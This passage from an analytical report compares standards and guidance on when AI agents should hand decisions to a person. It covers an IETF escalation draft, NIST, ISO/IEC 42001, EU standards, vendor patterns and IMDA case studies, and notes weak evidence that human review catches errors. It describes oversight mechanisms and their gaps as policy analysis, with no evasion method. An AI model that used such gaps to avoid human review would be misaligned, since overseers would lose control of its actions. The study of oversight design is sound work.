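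A more serious proposal is *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It specifies how an agent pauses, what information it sends to a person and how the person can respond, for example by approving the action with conditions. An agent can escalate when it lacks authority, when a policy requires escalation or when it judges that it needs human oversight.

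Sato's draft therefore uses the agent's own uncertainty, but it lists confidence calibration as an open issue. The draft is so far one person's proposal, and its "Standards Track" label describes what Sato hopes it will become. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it.

### NIST, ISO and the European standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has much more authority, but it is voluntary guidance, not a technical standard. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST recommends that organisations define, assess and document how people oversee their AI systems.

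NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, so the shop cannot get its threshold from the framework. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, whose main subjects include security, identity and interoperability. A standard for agent identity could help a system establish who authorised an action, but it would not determine when the agent should ask a person.

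ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a consensus standard from the two main international standards bodies. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, choose suitable controls and check regularly that its management process works. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets the standard.

But the standard covers how a company manages AI, not when a particular decision needs a person. Two shops could both be certified even if one sends refund claims above $100 to a clerk and the other sends only those above $10,000. Certification would show that each shop had a process for choosing and reviewing its limit, but not that either limit was right or that the clerk caught errors. ISO and IEC have also worked on separate guidance for human oversight, numbered 42105.

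The standards that CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting for the EU's AI Act could have more practical effect. The European Commission requested them, and one covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard would remain voluntary, but a company that didn't follow it would have to show in another way that its oversight was effective.

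### Wide agreement on stakes, little on confidence

The table compares six of these documents:

| Document | Type | Considers stakes | Uses the agent's confidence | How to set a threshold | Evidence that human checks work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework | Official guidance | Yes | Shows it to the reviewer | No method | Override rates and response times |
| NIST framework | Official guidance | Yes | No rule for single decisions | Organisation decides | Assessment of oversight processes |
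| ISO/IEC 42001 | Consensus standard | Yes | No rule for single decisions | Organisation decides | Audits of the management process |
| AWS | Vendor pattern | Yes | No | Adjust tiers if reviewers seem tired | Signs of fatigue in approval records |
| Gartner | Adviser's pattern | Yes | Separate trigger | No method | Random checks of the agent's work |
| ESCALATE.md | Vendor pattern | Fixed list of actions | No | Sample limit of $100 | Log of approvals |

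All six take the stakes into account. IMDA, AWS and Gartner also warn that indiscriminate human review causes delays or careless approvals. A company that sends every action to a person therefore goes against both official and commercial advice.

Confidence has less support, though Gartner and Sato treat uncertainty as a reason to ask, and Pan includes it among his factors. None of these sources explains how to weigh confidence against stakes or how to check whether the confidence is accurate, although the right threshold depends on that accuracy.

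The agreement on stakes is also less independent than it looks. IMDA collected its advice partly from companies, and its reading list includes material from AWS, OpenAI, Google and McKinsey. Pan cites MAS to support his argument. When a regulator and a vendor recommend the same tiers, one may have learned them from the other. The sources also give little evidence that tiers reduce harm, so their agreement mainly shows that people who write such guides find the idea sensible.

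The reasons for preferring tiers to confidence matter less for small, frequent decisions such as mug claims, but most of this advice would not lead the shop to check its agent's confidence even on those.

No document in the table calls for measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch. A company could follow IMDA's advice on audits and still not know whether its reviewers stop 14% or 90% of dangerous actions.

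### Adoption: case studies and sales figures

IMDA's framework includes 15 case studies of organisations using agents. Among them, Dayos, Tencent and the drug company MSD match the amount of oversight to risk. MSD divides its agents into five levels of autonomy and applies stricter checks to the higher levels. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands, and users can relax these rules for low-risk projects.

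Other companies always have a person review the result. At Bank of Singapore, AI agents draft reports on where a customer's wealth came from, and staff validate them. The recruitment software company X0PA leaves shortlisting and final selection to people.

None of the 15 describes sending a case to a person because the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. The nearest example is an agent from the software company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires. A language model and several automatic measures score each answer, and the agent revises the answer if the score is too low. The run ends after three failed attempts.

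The case studies come from a small, self-selected group of organisations, mostly describing their own products or systems. IMDA chose them to illustrate its framework, which has no confidence trigger, so companies that use one may have had no reason to mention it. They show that some organisations use risk tiers, but not how common this is. The academic survey by Wang, Li and Tian found no production system that adapted approvals to risk, but it covered a limited set of products and predates auto mode's change from an option to a default.

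Commercial sources give higher figures with less evidence. The ESCALATE.md website claims that 78% of organisations use agents that can act on external systems, but it names no source or sample. Even if correct, the figure would not show how many of those organisations ask a person before an agent acts, or how they decide when to ask.

Pan cites a McKinsey estimate for one bank's AI customer-service agent, in which human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of variable running costs and the text processed by the model for another 20% to 25%. If every review costs the same, halving the number of reviews would cut these costs by more than a third, while halving the price of the model would cut them by at most an eighth. This is a single example from a consultancy, quoted by a vendor, but it suggests why companies might adopt selective review even without evidence that it is safer.
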